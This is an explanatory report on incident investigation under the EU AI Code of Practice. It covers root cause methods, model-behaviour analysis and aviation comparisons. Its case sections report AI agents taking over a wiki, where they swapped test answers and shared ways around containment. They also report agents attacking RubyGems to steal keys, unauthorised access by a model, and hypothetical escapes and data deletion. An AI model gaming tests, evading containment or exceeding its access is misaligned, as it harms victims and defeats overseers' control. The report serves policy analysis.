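The Code prescribes no method, so a Signatory can choose its own. It should be able to defend the choice, since Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of their key decisions in managing systemic risk and their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or newer method. The invented case of the attack code shows how three common methods differ.

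The simplest is to keep asking "why", traditionally five times. The Japanese carmaker Toyota made this technique famous. The investigator starts from the harm and treats each answer as the subject of the next question:

1. Why did the user have working attack code? The model wrote it.
2. Why did the code reach the user? No filter blocked it.
3. Why did no filter block it? An engineer had switched the filter off.
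4. Why had the engineer done that? It was also blocking customers' legitimate work.
5. Why could the engineer do it alone? The company had no rule that required a second approval.

The exercise takes minutes and reaches an organisational cause. But each question allows only one answer. The second "why" led away from the model, so the investigator never asked why it had failed to refuse. Another investigator might have asked that instead and never discovered the missing rule. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, notes that the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service, among others, promote the technique, but that its popularity is not based on evidence that it works.

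A fault tree follows several branches of possible causes. Engineers developed the method for missile systems in the early 1960s. The investigator writes the unwanted event at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what would have been enough to produce the event above. An "AND" gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an "OR" gate joins alternatives. Here the top event is that attack code reaches the user. This requires the model to write the code AND the filter to let it through. The model might write the code because its training never covered such requests OR because the user disguised the request. The filter might let the code through because the filter was off OR because it missed the code. The tree gives four possible combinations of causes, and the investigator uses the evidence to rule some of them out.

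If the probability of each failure is known, the tree can also be used to calculate the probability of the incident. Suppose the model complies with one such request in ten and a working filter misses one piece of attack code in fifty. If the two failures were independent, code would get through in 1 of 500 attempts. But a disguise that gets a request past the model could also get the code past the filter, so the failures may well not be independent, and the true figure would then be higher. Fault trees are good at showing how technical failures combine, but they are poorly suited to a cause such as commercial pressure, which makes many failures somewhat more likely but is not enough to produce any of them by itself.

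Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, designed her method for causes of that sort. Causal Analysis based on System Theory, or CAST, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, even if each part worked as intended. An investigator using CAST goes through five steps:

1. Define the system, the hazard and the limits that should have prevented the loss, and gather the basic facts.
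2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. Examine each controller's part in the loss, and why its actions seemed sensible at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication, conflicting goals or gradual changes in practice.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

In the example, the third step might show that the engineer received customer complaints about the filter every day but never saw how many attacks it stopped. Switching it off then looks like a reasonable response to one-sided information. Disciplining the engineer would achieve little, because a successor would see the same complaints. CAST suits the broad reading of item 8 better than the other two methods, but it takes longer and depends on staff speaking openly to investigators appointed by their own employer.

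### One root cause or many

Peerally and colleagues argue that the first problem with root cause analysis is its name. The term implies that an incident has one cause or a small number of causes, so investigators write a simple linear story that leaves out how several factors interacted. In their view, timelines and the "five whys" make this worse because both focus on the sequence of events rather than the whole system.

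Their main example is a routine cataract operation in which staff implanted the wrong lens. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that double-checking had failed. The hospital responded with a new protocol on the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. The first analysis was accurate as far as it went, but the hospital's response relied on people being more careful, and the same error was still possible.

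Peerally and colleagues also describe investigators who stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out problems beyond the organisation's remit or capacity to fix. An AI company may be similarly tempted to blame a malicious user or a customer's badly written document rather than its own decision to release a model early. No independent investigator has to check the company's choice of root cause, and GovAI notes that limited, voluntary investigations of recent incidents identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

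When a hospital depends on equipment suppliers it does not control, its investigators tend to attribute the whole problem to the hospital. The same difficulty arises when a model runs inside another company's product. A Signatory can change its model but not the customer's database, so an analysis limited to what it can change may miss part of the explanation.

The word "cause" can mislead. The patient-safety primer *Root Cause Analysis* compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, with harm reaching a patient only when the holes in several slices line up. Calling one or more of the holes "causes" may draw attention away from how the layers relate to each other, so some specialists prefer the term "systems analysis".

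Root cause analysis also has defenders. Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016), a newsletter replying to Peerally and colleagues, accepts most of the pitfalls they describe. It still calls root cause analysis probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture. That condition matters because a company without such a culture would probably misuse any other method too.

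In practice, a complete list of factors can hide what needs fixing, because almost everything about a company contributes to its incidents in some way. If a report gives equal weight to forty factors, including the missing approval rule, the company can fix five easy ones and claim progress without adding the rule. A short account of what went wrong is easier to act on, and easier for a regulator to check a year later.

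Both sides have a point, and a report can satisfy both by listing the contributing factors and ranking them, with reasons. Two useful criteria are how much the risk would fall without the factor, and whether the Signatory or someone else could remove it. Item 8 suits this approach because it refers to "factors" in the plural. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, the *Reporting Template* (2025), likewise has a field for "possible root causes /causative factors" in the final report.

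### Finding out why a model produced an output

These methods are of limited use unless the investigator can explain the model's own behaviour. Engineers can usually trace an ordinary program's error to a line of code, but a language model's answer comes from billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand. The Code gives no instructions for investigating such an answer. The nearest guidance is the glossary's entry on "internal validity", which concerns tests of models. Its examples include re-running a test under different conditions, varying its individual parts, inspecting trajectories closely and using written reasoning that reflects the model's inner workings. An investigator can apply the same techniques to an incident.

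The investigation starts with the logs. Ideally they contain the full input and output, the model's version and settings, and every tool call. They show what the model received and did, and in what order, but not which events mattered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents and tested whether language models could identify the agent and the step responsible. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step. Newer models probably do better, but the study shows that a decisive error can be hard to find even in a complete record.

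In the second technique, replay, the investigator gives the same version of the model the same input again, then changes one part of the input and compares the outputs. A single replay proves little because a model's answers can vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt, even with the setting that should make a model always choose the most likely next word. The answers varied because the arithmetic changed slightly with the number of other requests on the server. The company removed the variation with modified software, but an incident on an ordinary server will have happened without it. Investigators therefore need many runs and should report how often each result occurs. Replay is hardest for agents, since nobody can restore a live website or a victim's network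 to its state on the day.

A model's chain of thought is a good source of hypotheses for a replay to test, but a factor it doesn't mention may still have influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

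Interpretability research examines the model's internal calculations directly. Researchers identify patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, trace how one leads to another, and then suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the traces captured only part of what the model was doing. The technique requires access to the model's weights, so only the provider, or someone the provider has given access, can use it on a closed model.

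Finally, the cause may lie in training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches trillions of words of training data for passages that match an output exactly. They warn that a match does not show that the passage caused the output. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model without the passage, which is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers can estimate the effect with less computation, but only approximately. A model can also acquire a habit from the rewards it receives in training, so the habit may have no source passage.

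A Signatory may thus be unable to explain why its model produced an output, even after a serious effort. It should then report the explanations it tested, the results and what remains unknown. The Code lists a lack of model explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk, so it is useful for the AI Office to know that a Signatory could not find the cause.

### An invented example: a tenfold dose

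A hospital uses an assistant built on a provider's model. A nurse asks it for a patient's insulin dose. The software retrieves a hospital document that gives the dose as "4U", where U stands for "units". The assistant answers "40 units", ten times the correct dose, and the patient suffers serious harm.

The provider has the full log and suspects that the abbreviation "4U" caused the error. Its engineers replay the conversation 100 times with the original document, and the model gives the tenfold dose 37 times. They then replace "4U" with "4 units", leave everything else unchanged and replay the conversation another 100 times. The model now gives the tenfold dose 4 times.

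The difference between the two error rates is 0.37 − 0.04 = 0.33. To find out how much of this could be chance, the engineers calculate the standard error:

√(0.37 × 0.63 / 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) ≈ 0.052

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.23 to 0.43. The interval is far from zero, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

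The engineers can also estimate the attributable share, the proportion of errors in the original setting that would disappear with the clearer wording. It is (0.37 − 0.04) / 0.37, or about 89 percent. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only four errors in the second set of runs, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 71 to 96 percent.

Since the engineers changed nothing else, these results are strong evidence that the abbreviation makes the error more likely in this conversation. If the replays reproduce the conditions of the incident, the model would probably have given the correct dose had the document been clear. But the abbreviation is neither sufficient nor necessary for the error, because the model answered correctly 63 times out of 100 with the abbreviation in place and made the same error four times without it.

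Attributable shares can add up to more than 100 percent, so the abbreviation's 89 percent does not leave only 11 percent for everything else. Suppose the engineers restore the original document but add an instruction to check every dose against the normal range, and the error rate falls to 3 in 100. By the same formula, the missing instruction has an attributable share of about 92 percent. The two shares add up to 181 percent because either change alone would prevent most of the errors. The replays thus identify two effective remedies, but they cannot determine whether the abbreviation or the missing instruction is "the" root cause.

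The replays also don't show why the model misreads the abbreviation, why the hospital still used it, or why nobody questioned the dose before the injection. A narrow analysis under item 8 would describe the wrong answer, the ambiguous document and the results of the replays. A broader one would also explain why the provider never tested the model on abbreviated doses, and state whether anyone was responsible for deciding to do so.

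The provider may have had no systemic risk mitigation meant to prevent dosing errors, because the four systemic risks that every Signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. If it treated the named mitigations as the whole of item 8, it might have nothing to report beyond the inputs. But "including" introduces only a minimum, so the provider should still report the missing instruction and the gap in its testing.

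### Patterns and near misses

An analysis of one incident can show what probably caused it, but not how often the same cause occurs elsewhere. Item 9, on patterns and near misses, helps show how common the cause is.

In the example, suppose the hospital lets the provider search three months of dosing conversations. The provider finds 80 in which a retrieved document used the abbreviation, and the assistant gave a tenfold dose in 26 of them, or about 33 percent. Pharmacists caught the error each time. In 4,000 other dosing conversations, the assistant made such an error 8 times, or 0.2 percent. The 26 near misses show that the problem recurs in ordinary use, at a rate close to the 37 percent in the replays. Without the abbreviation, the error rate is much lower in ordinary use than the 4 percent in the replays, which suggests that something else about the incident, perhaps the length of the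 conversation, also made an error more likely.

The AI Office could not have told from the count of 26 near misses alone whether the abbreviation was dangerous or merely common. It also needed the number of conversations in which the error could have occurred. Even with both numbers, these data are weaker evidence of cause than a replay, because conversations with the abbreviation may differ from the others in other ways. For instance, older hospital documents might contain both more abbreviations and more mistakes. Monitoring also finds only what someone notices or searches for, so a count of near misses can be low because the system is safe or because nobody looked for them.

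The final wording of item 9 is broader than the third draft because it covers patterns of any kind and no longer requires the near misses to have come before the incident. The second change matters because a cluster of near misses after a repair is good evidence that the repair missed the cause. But the final wording is also narrower, because the patterns must come from post-market monitoring, which the glossary defines as beginning when the provider places the model on the market. If an agent almost escaped from a test environment three times before release and succeeded on the fourth attempt, the first three attempts would fall outside item 9. They would still belong in the root cause analysis if they reveal a weakness that the provider knew about and did not fix.

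A provider must also update its Model Report if near misses materially undermine its case that a model's systemic risks are acceptable, even if those near misses involved a similar model from another company. It would be odd for the update to describe a pattern that the incident report left out.

Peerally and colleagues recommend this kind of aggregated analysis because investigators who study incidents one at a time may put a lot of resources into preventing a rare event and neglect the conditions behind many others. At national level, it can also reveal that a product needs to be redesigned, which no single department would have discovered from its own case. A Signatory sees only the incidents that involve its own models. If three companies each report a misread abbreviation as a one-off error in a customer's document, only the AI Office can notice that all three models share the same weakness.

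## Remedial measures and what the AI Office has asked about them

A provider investigates the causes of an incident mainly to decide what to change. Under Measure 9.2, it reports what, "if anything", it has done or intends to do in response (item 6) and what, if anything, it recommends that the AI Office and national authorities do (item 7). Because both items are due before the root cause analysis, the first measures a provider reports will usually be meant to contain the damage, such as closing an account or taking a model offline.

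### Measures without a stated cause

The words "if anything" allow a provider to answer "nothing", but Measure 1.2 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues limits that freedom by requiring mitigations that include "addressing serious incidents as appropriate". A provider that had already retired the model might have good reason to do nothing more, but one that still sells it probably would not.

Neither item requires the provider to match its measures to the causes it has identified. In the invented case of the tenfold dose, the provider could identify a misread abbreviation as the root cause, but report only that it added a warning to the assistant and wrote to the hospital. The report would cover every item even though the model would still misread "4U".

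No item requires evidence that a measure works, either. In the same example, an instruction to check every dose cut the error rate in replays from 37 to 3 in 100. The entry "added an instruction to check doses" would satisfy item 6 with or without those figures. The strength of such evidence also depends on the number of replays. If the engineers tried another fix and saw no errors in 100 replays, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, because a model that fails 3 times in 100 has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 replays without an error. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.2 percent, they would need about 1,500 error-free replays.

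There are good reasons not to tie every measure to a proven cause. A provider should switch off a dangerous agent before it knows why the agent misbehaved, and one measure can address several causes. These reasons are weaker for the final report, which the provider can write up to 60 days after adopting its measures. A useful final report would state which cause each measure addresses, when the measure took effect and how the provider tested it.

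The Code mostly leaves checks on remedies to documents other than the incident report. Recital (a) recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether mitigations are effective, and the Model Report must describe the limitations of safety mitigations. The AI Office may therefore have to consult another document, perhaps months later, to learn whether a remedy worked.

Choosing a remedy may also involve a conflict of interest. Measure 8.1 treats managing the response to serious incidents as part of "systemic risk ownership". Under the arrangement the Code presumes adequate, executives who also run activities such as research or product development hold this responsibility. They know the systems well, but a remedy that delays a release also hurts their own part of the business. The arrangement includes a separate executive, without such a role, who supports and monitors their work.

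Item 7 is most useful when the provider cannot carry out the remedy itself. If someone alters an openly released model, the provider cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, but it can recommend that the authorities warn likely victims and that the AI Office alert other providers whose models may share the weakness. The Code does not require the AI Office to respond, whereas aviation has a system for tracking safety recommendations.

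### When an incident counts as resolved

Under the glossary's definition, an incident is resolved once the Signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The definition does not require the Signatory to know the cause, to show that the measures work, or to obtain the AI Office's agreement.

The meaning of "adopted" is not entirely clear, but the better reading is that an adopted measure has been put into effect. In ordinary usage, a company can adopt a measure just by deciding on it. However, Commitment 1 describes a "Framework adoption process" that includes implementing the Framework, which suggests that adopting a measure also includes implementing it. A measure that has only been decided on mitigates nothing, though one that is in effect can still fail.

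Suppose an agent wipes a manufacturer's production data. Within a week, the provider pays to rebuild the data, blocks its agents from running deletion commands and starts testing its other models for the same behaviour. The incident is arguably resolved on day 7, although nobody knows why the agent deleted the data. The final report, including the root cause analysis, is then due by day 67. If the cause is still unknown, the provider records that in the report and the scheduled reporting ends. The Code does not provide for a supplement if engineers find the cause in the fourth month, though the general duty to report relevant information without undue delay would arguably still apply.

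The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, and therefore none for finishing the analysis. A provider that adopts no corrective measures never has to submit a final report, only updates every four weeks.

The duty to investigate causes limits how far a provider can take advantage of this. The duty applies whether or not the incident is resolved, so a provider that never began an investigation would breach its commitment. If engineers confirm a cause on 3 June, the provider must include it in the next update rather than wait for the final report.

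These rules make it hard to withhold a known cause, but they do much less to prevent a slow investigation. A provider could send six updates over 24 weeks, truthfully reporting in each that it is still investigating the cause. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that the delay had become "undue", or that the provider was not really investigating. This would be easier to judge if each update gave a target date for finishing the analysis, but the Code does not require one.

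### What a causal finding should change elsewhere

A finding about causes should also change how the provider manages risk. The Code connects incidents to several other processes and documents, including the Safety and Security Framework, which describes the provider's general approach to managing systemic risk.

| Process or document | Provision | How an incident affects it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
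| Risk identification | Measure 2.1 | Incidents and near misses inform the list of possible systemic risks | In a full risk assessment |
| Risk estimation | Measure 3.4 | Incident information informs the estimated probability and severity of harm | In a full risk assessment |
| Framework assessment | Measure 1.3 | Incidents that probably indicate unacceptable risks are grounds for a new assessment | When such grounds arise, and otherwise every 12 months |
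| Model Report | Measure 7.6 | Incidents are an example of grounds for an update | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |

Whether a provider needs to change its list of risks or its risk estimates depends on the cause of the incident. Suppose a provider estimated that an agent would escape in one test out of 1,000 and that an alarm would catch 99 out of 100 escapes, so it expected one undetected escape in 100,000 tests. After an incident, the root cause analysis shows that the alarm went to an inbox nobody read. The expected rate of undetected escapes is then one in 1,000, a hundred times higher. The provider needs to change its estimate, but it may not need to change its list of risks, which already included loss of control. If the provider committed in its Framework to having staff respond to alarms, it must also record the failure to follow the Framework, and the reasons, in its next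 Framework assessment.

If the alarm worked but the agent found a way out nobody had imagined, the provider would need a new risk scenario and probably new tests. An incident report that recorded only "escape from a test environment" would not show which of these changes was needed.

Measure 7.6 gives examples of events that may undermine the Model Report's case that a model's risks are acceptable, including that serious incidents or near misses "have occurred". Measure 1.3 is narrower because the incidents must be likely to indicate unacceptable risk. Read literally, Measure 7.6 makes every serious incident or near miss a reason to update the Model Report, which is reasonable for serious incidents but excessive for every near miss. A provider that decides against an update after a serious incident should at least be able to explain why its case still holds.

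Other grounds for updating a Model Report under Measure 7.6 depend directly on the incident's cause. Each report lists foreseeable conditions under which its case that the model's risks are acceptable would fail. An update is due if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's abilities, tendencies or uses change materially, or if developments show that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. In the example, the unread inbox would be a ground for an update if the original case relied on the alarm.

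If a provider retrains a model after an incident, and this deliberate change materially undermines the existing case that the model's risks are acceptable, the provider must complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the changed version. This requirement protects against hasty fixes that create new dangers, but it could also delay urgent fixes. The provider could restrict access to the model in the meantime.

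Routine updates are a weaker safeguard. Providers normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. An incident may reveal a tendency that the model always had. The model has not strictly changed in that case, so the incident itself has to be the reason for the update.

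Updated Frameworks and Model Reports must each include a changelog explaining how and why the document changed. These changelogs are the closest the Code comes to requiring a provider to connect a remedy to a cause. A causal finding recorded in a changelog could also become public, because Signatories must publish summaries of both documents where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The provider gives the AI Office access to the updated document within five business days of confirming the update, although Measure 7.7 allows a further delay of up to 15 business days for Model Reports under certain conditions.

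### OpenAI's report on the German wiki

In spring 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), they left about 18,000 messages in which they swapped answers to test questions and shared ways around the barriers meant to contain them. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, called it a case of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and promised a framework for disclosing such events.

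On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. He called such reports "not just a tick-box" and said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*).

Regnier's remark concerns item 6, especially its forward-looking part, and sets a stricter standard than the item's wording. Recital (i) requires Signatories to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, but a spokesperson's answer to reporters is hardly formal guidance. Regnier was speaking about incident reports in general, and Euractiv describes the statement as a warning to the industry, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's report was vague.

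The report is confidential, so outsiders do not know which measures it contains. A precise entry might state which agents lost the ability to post on outside websites, from what date, and how engineers tested the restriction. OpenAI's disclosure framework, which it announced on 16 September, might have brought the incident to light sooner, but it would not have stopped the agents from posting.

Regnier did not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it on time. Satter reported for Reuters on 5 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. If they learned of it on 10 August, for example, and the 15-day deadline applied, the report was due by 25 August.

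It is also unclear whether any deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. If this was not a serious incident in the legal sense, OpenAI reported it voluntarily and had no duty to send updates or a final report. The AI Office could then have a description of the remedies but never receive a root cause analysis.

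Accounts of the filing also conflict. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Reuters and AFP both quoted a named spokesperson's confirmation, which is stronger evidence that a report arrived. The Commission may have received a report without regarding it as a formal notification of a serious incident. That would explain the conflict, but the Commission has not said so publicly.

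### The missing report on RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages written in the Ruby programming language. In May 2026, its maintainers suspended new registrations during what looked like a malicious attack involving hundreds of packages. On 11 September, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes the evidence that OpenAI agents were responsible for the attack. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, a language model appeared to have written the code, and the packages fetched files in much the same way as the wiki agents, which Willison finds the most convincing evidence. The agents also tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, and it is not clear whether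 they succeeded.

Kovacs (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was investigating a report linking its AI agents to an attack on the RubyGems registry. OpenAI has since said that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

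If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI first had reason to suspect its agents on 11 September, the initial report was due by 16 September. The duty also covers a reasonable suspicion, so even if OpenAI had confirmed only harmless use, that would not settle whether it had to report. But a failed attempt to steal keys may not be serious enough to report, so the missing report does not prove that OpenAI broke the rules.

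Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly. But OpenAI reported the wiki takeover even though it caused no obvious harm, which complicates that explanation. It might have reported the wiki incident and not the RubyGems one because it had accepted the researchers' account of only the first.

The two incidents may share a cause. If so, the AI Office would want to know whether OpenAI's measures after the wiki takeover would also have prevented the attack on RubyGems. OpenAI could report the incidents jointly only if they fell within the same reporting timelines. A final report on the wiki takeover might also reveal the connection under item 9, if the model was already on the market.

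### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office can also ask for information directly. It sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

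In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research activities.

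*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Commission spokesperson's description of the questions. The table compares these questions with the closest requirements in the Code.

| What the Commission asked | Closest requirement in the Code |
|---|---|
| How many incidents happened | None, since reports cover individual incidents or groups of similar ones |
| Where the EU was affected | Item 2, which covers the harm and the victims but not their location |
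| How the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices | Item 6, and the changelogs of the Framework and the Model Report |
| Whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor | Measure 7.5, on information in the Model Report |

The AI Office's question about the number of incidents suggests that it could not get a reliable total by counting reports. An obvious reason is that outside researchers identified OpenAI's likely role in the RubyGems case before the company had filed anything. But the question does not show that the companies concealed reportable incidents, because a full count could include events below the legal threshold.

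The AI Office probably asked about effects in the EU because of a gap in the Code rather than in any company's answers. A provider can name the victim and describe the harm without mentioning which of the victim's servers or customers were in Europe. The AI Office may also need to know where the effects occurred to decide how far EU law applies.

The question about changed practices overlaps most with item 6, so it is the best hint that the companies said too little about their remedies. OpenAI had already published its remedies for the July intrusion, but the AI Office evidently wanted more. However, the documents it found insufficient may have been public posts or other voluntary material rather than incident reports. The companies may also have still been changing their practices, in which case even a good initial report would have been out of date by October.

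The spokesperson did not mention the AI Office asking why the models behaved as they did. The AI Office may already have had adequate root cause analyses, it may have been waiting for the final reports, or the spokesperson may have left the question out. Both the requests and the replies would have to be public to settle this.

The question about monitoring concerns future investigations as well as past ones. One example in Measure 7.5 of information that belongs in a Model Report is that a model's chain of thought has become less legible to humans. If providers can follow less of a model's reasoning, they will have less evidence for explaining the next incident or checking that a remedy has changed the model's behaviour.

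The information about changed practices again comes from the companies themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results. Verifying a corrective measure could mean repeating the provider's test on the repaired model.

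## Aviation occurrence and accident reports

European aviation uses two kinds of report, written by different parties, to explain failures. Pilots, engineers and other workers file an occurrence report within days of an event that endangered a flight or could have, and their employer then analyses the event. After an accident or a very close call, an independent state authority investigates and publishes an accident investigation report, often a year or more later. Under the Code of Practice, a single company handles both the initial report and the investigation for its own model.

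Under the AI Act, a serious incident has led to grave harm, whereas in aviation the term means an event in which an accident was highly likely but did not happen. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the international standard for accident investigation from the UN's aviation agency, notes that accidents and serious incidents differ only in their result. A near-collision between two airliners can therefore receive the same kind of investigation as a collision.

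### What an occurrence report contains

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or could do so if uncorrected. Reporting is mandatory if the event may represent a significant risk and falls into one of the categories in Article 4, such as near collisions, fuel problems and structural defects. Regulation (EU) 2015/1018 lists these events in detail. Organisations must also run a voluntary reporting system for everything else, including hazards that have not yet led to an event.

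Individuals such as pilots in command, engineers who design or maintain aircraft, air traffic staff and ground handlers must report an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. Their employer then has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the occurrence to pass the details to the national authority, or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) if EASA certified or approved the employer. For example, an engineer who finds a cracked part on 1 June must report it by 4 June. If the engineer reports it on 4 June and the employer first learns of the crack from that report, the employer's deadline is 7 June.

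Annex I of the regulation requires every report to include a headline, a file number and status, the date and place, the class and category of the occurrence, a narrative, the type of event and a risk classification. Reports involving an aircraft must also give its model, operator and phase of flight, and reports of injuries must give their number and severity. An authority may enter "unknown" for information it has not received, but it should avoid this where possible and complete the field later.

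Organisations and authorities must keep these reports in databases that are compatible with ECCAIRS and ADREP. ECCAIRS is the software that all member states use to store occurrence reports. ADREP is ICAO's taxonomy, a shared set of terms and codes for describing occurrences. The version that ICAO introduced in 2000 coded each occurrence in layers. "Events" recorded what happened and in what order, such as an engine failure followed by an emergency landing. "Descriptive factors" added detail to each event, and "explanatory factors" covered the reasons, such as fatigue or an unclear manual. Shared codes let analysts count engine failures across Europe even when the reports are in different languages.

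A shared vocabulary is only useful if people apply it consistently, and two people may choose different codes for the same pilot's description. The European Union warns in the regulation's recitals that inaccurate data can produce misleading trends and direct effort to the wrong problems. Organisations and authorities must therefore check the stored report against the details they first collected. The recitals also say that the exchanged information should not be used to benchmark safety performance. A high number of reports may mean only that an airline is better at noticing problems.

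Annex I has no general field for causes. The closest is "ATM contribution", which records whether air traffic management contributed to the occurrence. The mandatory fields mainly describe what happened, and the follow-up analysis explains why.

### The follow-up analysis

Article 13 requires each organisation to analyse the occurrences it collects, identify the hazards behind them and decide on any corrective or preventive action. It does not mention root causes or prescribe a method. An airline could analyse a single event or a group of similar ones. Analysing a group makes it easier to find a weakness that looks trivial in any single report.

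The organisation must send its analysis to the authority only if it identifies an actual or potential safety risk. It then has 30 days from the worker's notification to send its preliminary results, "if any", and the action it plans to take. Final results, "where required", are due as soon as they are available and in principle within three months of the notification. The engineer reported the part on 4 June, so the deadlines would be 4 July and 4 September.

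These deadlines leave the organisation some discretion. The phrase "in principle" allows for longer investigations, and the organisation itself judges whether there is a risk to report. To limit that discretion, the authority can request preliminary or final results whenever it has received notice of an occurrence but no complete analysis.

The regulation is stricter about remedies. An organisation that identifies a necessary action must implement it in a timely manner and have a process for monitoring whether it works. The authority has access to the analysis and also monitors the action. If it finds the action inadequate, it must ensure that the organisation does more. The analysis and follow-up also go into the European Central Repository, a shared database of occurrence reports, where authorities in other countries can find them.

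### The rule against apportioning blame

Occurrence reporting depends on people who may be describing their own mistakes. Article 1 of the regulation therefore states that the sole objective of reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to attribute blame or liability. Member states, EASA and organisations may use information about occurrences only to maintain or improve aviation safety.

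The Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing has a similar aim, but aviation workers also have specific legal protections. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter has disclosed. Authorities may not use a report against the reporter, or anyone it mentions, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Subject to national criminal law, states may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only because someone reported them.

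These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation calls this approach "just culture". It protects a mechanic who reports misreading an ambiguous manual, but not one who knowingly signs off a part without inspecting it.

Accident investigations follow the same principle. Under *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), they may "in no case be concerned with apportioning blame or liability", and every report must state that its purpose is prevention. A prosecutor can still investigate the same crash separately. A court, or another authority with the power under national law, can also order the disclosure of protected records, including cockpit voice recordings, if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to current and future investigations.

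### Investigators and flight recorders

Every accident and serious incident involving an aircraft within the scope of EU aviation law requires a safety investigation. The main exceptions are some drones and light aircraft when nobody died or was seriously injured. The investigating authority decides how extensive the investigation will be, considering the event's consequences and the lessons it expects to learn. An event without casualties can therefore justify an extensive investigation if it reveals an important danger.

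The authority must be independent of aviation regulators and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its work. Independence from the regulator matters because the regulator approved the aircraft and may have made one of the mistakes that led to the crash. The authority may not seek or take instructions, and it must have its own budget and qualified staff. In 2016, ICAO adopted an amendment that made having an independent investigation authority an international standard.

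Completely separating investigators from manufacturers and regulators would be impractical because manufacturers and regulators know the aircraft best. EASA and national aviation authorities can therefore send advisers, who may examine wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and take part in technical tests. The advisers may not take part in such activities when these relate to determining the causes or drafting recommendations. The lead investigator has unrestricted access to the accident site and to relevant records held by the manufacturer and the airline, and can require witnesses to produce evidence.

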